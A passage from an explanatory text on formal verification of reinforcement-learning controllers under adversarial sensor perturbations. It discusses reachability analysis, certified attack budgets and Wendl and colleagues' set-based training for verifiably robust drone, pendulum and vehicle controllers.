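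Reachability analysis, a common approach, computes at each step a set containing every state the machine could be in, whichever permitted sensor readings it has received so far. If none of these sets touches an unsafe region, the controller is safe for the period checked. The sets are usually larger than necessary because calculating them exactly would take too long. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that early tools for learned controllers often made the sets much too large.

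The one-variable drone shows how such errors grow. With a = 1.2, k = 1.2 and a budget of one metre, a drone that starts at its goal never gets more than 1.2 metres away. A simple program that tracks the range of positions and the range of commands separately must combine the worst position with the worst command, even if the controller would never issue that command there. Its limit on the distance is 1.2 metres after the first step, then 4.1, 11 and 27.6 metres after the next three. Better programs track which commands go with which positions, but a neural network's nonlinear layers still introduce some error at every step. *Vancomycert* (2026) explains that this build-up restricts such tools to finite periods. Guarantees without a time limit need a different kind of proof, such as a barrier certificate, which shows that the machine never leaves a safe region.

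A formal check can also cover safety without considering return. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, calculate an attack budget that a controller can withstand without entering an unsafe state. At each step, their program finds every action that a permitted false reading might cause and simulates each one. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, the program tries a larger budget. The number of branches can grow quickly, since two possible actions at each of 20 steps give about a million. The method also assumes a known starting state and a machine that always responds to the same action in the same way.

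### Training for verification

A controller may be robust but too difficult to verify. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore bring set calculations into training. One step goes as follows:

1. The program forms the set of all readings within ε of the true state.
2. It passes the whole set through the controller's network. At each nonlinear layer, it encloses the result in a slightly larger set of a simple shape.
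3. The output set contains every action that an attacker could cause, and the simulator carries out the action at its centre.
4. The update moves the centre towards actions with a higher critic value and shrinks the set.

The penalty on the size of the output set is

(η/ε) · Σ ln(dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the width of the set in component i of the action and η is a weight. Because of the logarithm, halving a width always reduces the penalty by the same amount, however small the set already is. A constant controller would have widths of zero and a penalty of minus infinity, so η has to leave enough influence to the return. Wendl and colleagues found that very large values slowed learning or prevented it from reaching a good controller.

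A second version also passes the set of actions through the critic and penalises the width of the resulting range of values. In both versions, the controllers have two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. Wendl and colleagues verified them on four tasks:

| Task | Numbers in the state | Period verified |
|---|---|---|
| Drone holding its altitude | 2 | 3 seconds |
| Drone holding its position in a vertical plane | 6 | 3 seconds |
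| Pendulum staying upright | 2 | 3 seconds |
| Vehicle reaching a goal past an obstacle | 4 | 8 seconds |

Wendl and colleagues report that set-based training allowed verification at attack budgets up to nine times larger than standard training did. On the altitude task, they verified that a controller trained at a budget of 0.10 was stable at 0.15.

Controllers were also trained with three kinds of adversarial attack. Those trained on either of the two simpler attacks did better than standard controllers under that attack. But none of the three kinds of training produced a better verified return than standard training. The verified return covers every permitted attack.

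A low verified return can mean that a damaging attack exists or that the calculated sets are too large, so it doesn't prove that adversarial training failed to make the controllers more robust. On the navigation task, two of four verification programs verified the standard controller, so the other two failed because of their own limitations. All four verified the set-based controller, and one of them took 2 seconds instead of 423. Part of the ninefold improvement may therefore come from controllers being easier to verify rather than harder to attack.

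Wendl and colleagues also left the closest alternatives out of their comparison: RADIAL, WocaR and one version of the smoothness penalty. These methods calculate limits on the network's output during training, so they too might produce controllers that are easier to verify. The comparison covered only methods that train on individual false readings or smooth the controller's response to them.

The version of set-based training that shrinks only the set of actions did best at large attack budgets, but it could do worse than standard training at small budgets or without an attack. On the altitude task, its drone reached the goal more slowly. The version that also shrinks the critic's range took about five times as long to train as standard learning on the three tasks timed.

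The method can train controllers for harder machines, but existing tools can't verify them. Wendl and colleagues trained a controller for Hopper, which took nearly eight times as long as standard training, but had to test it with random errors and MAD attacks instead. Network size is only one obstacle. Andam and colleagues used similarly small networks, with two layers of 64 neurons, for their simulated robots, but verification tools don't yet support the robots' complicated dynamics, which include contact with the ground.

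Even a successful proof applies only to the mathematical model of the machine and the assumed attack budget. The guarantee no longer holds if a real drone is heavier than its model, or if an attacker can shift its position reading by more than that budget. Attack tests don't need such a model and can run on the actual machine, as they did on the walking robot and the small indoor vehicle.
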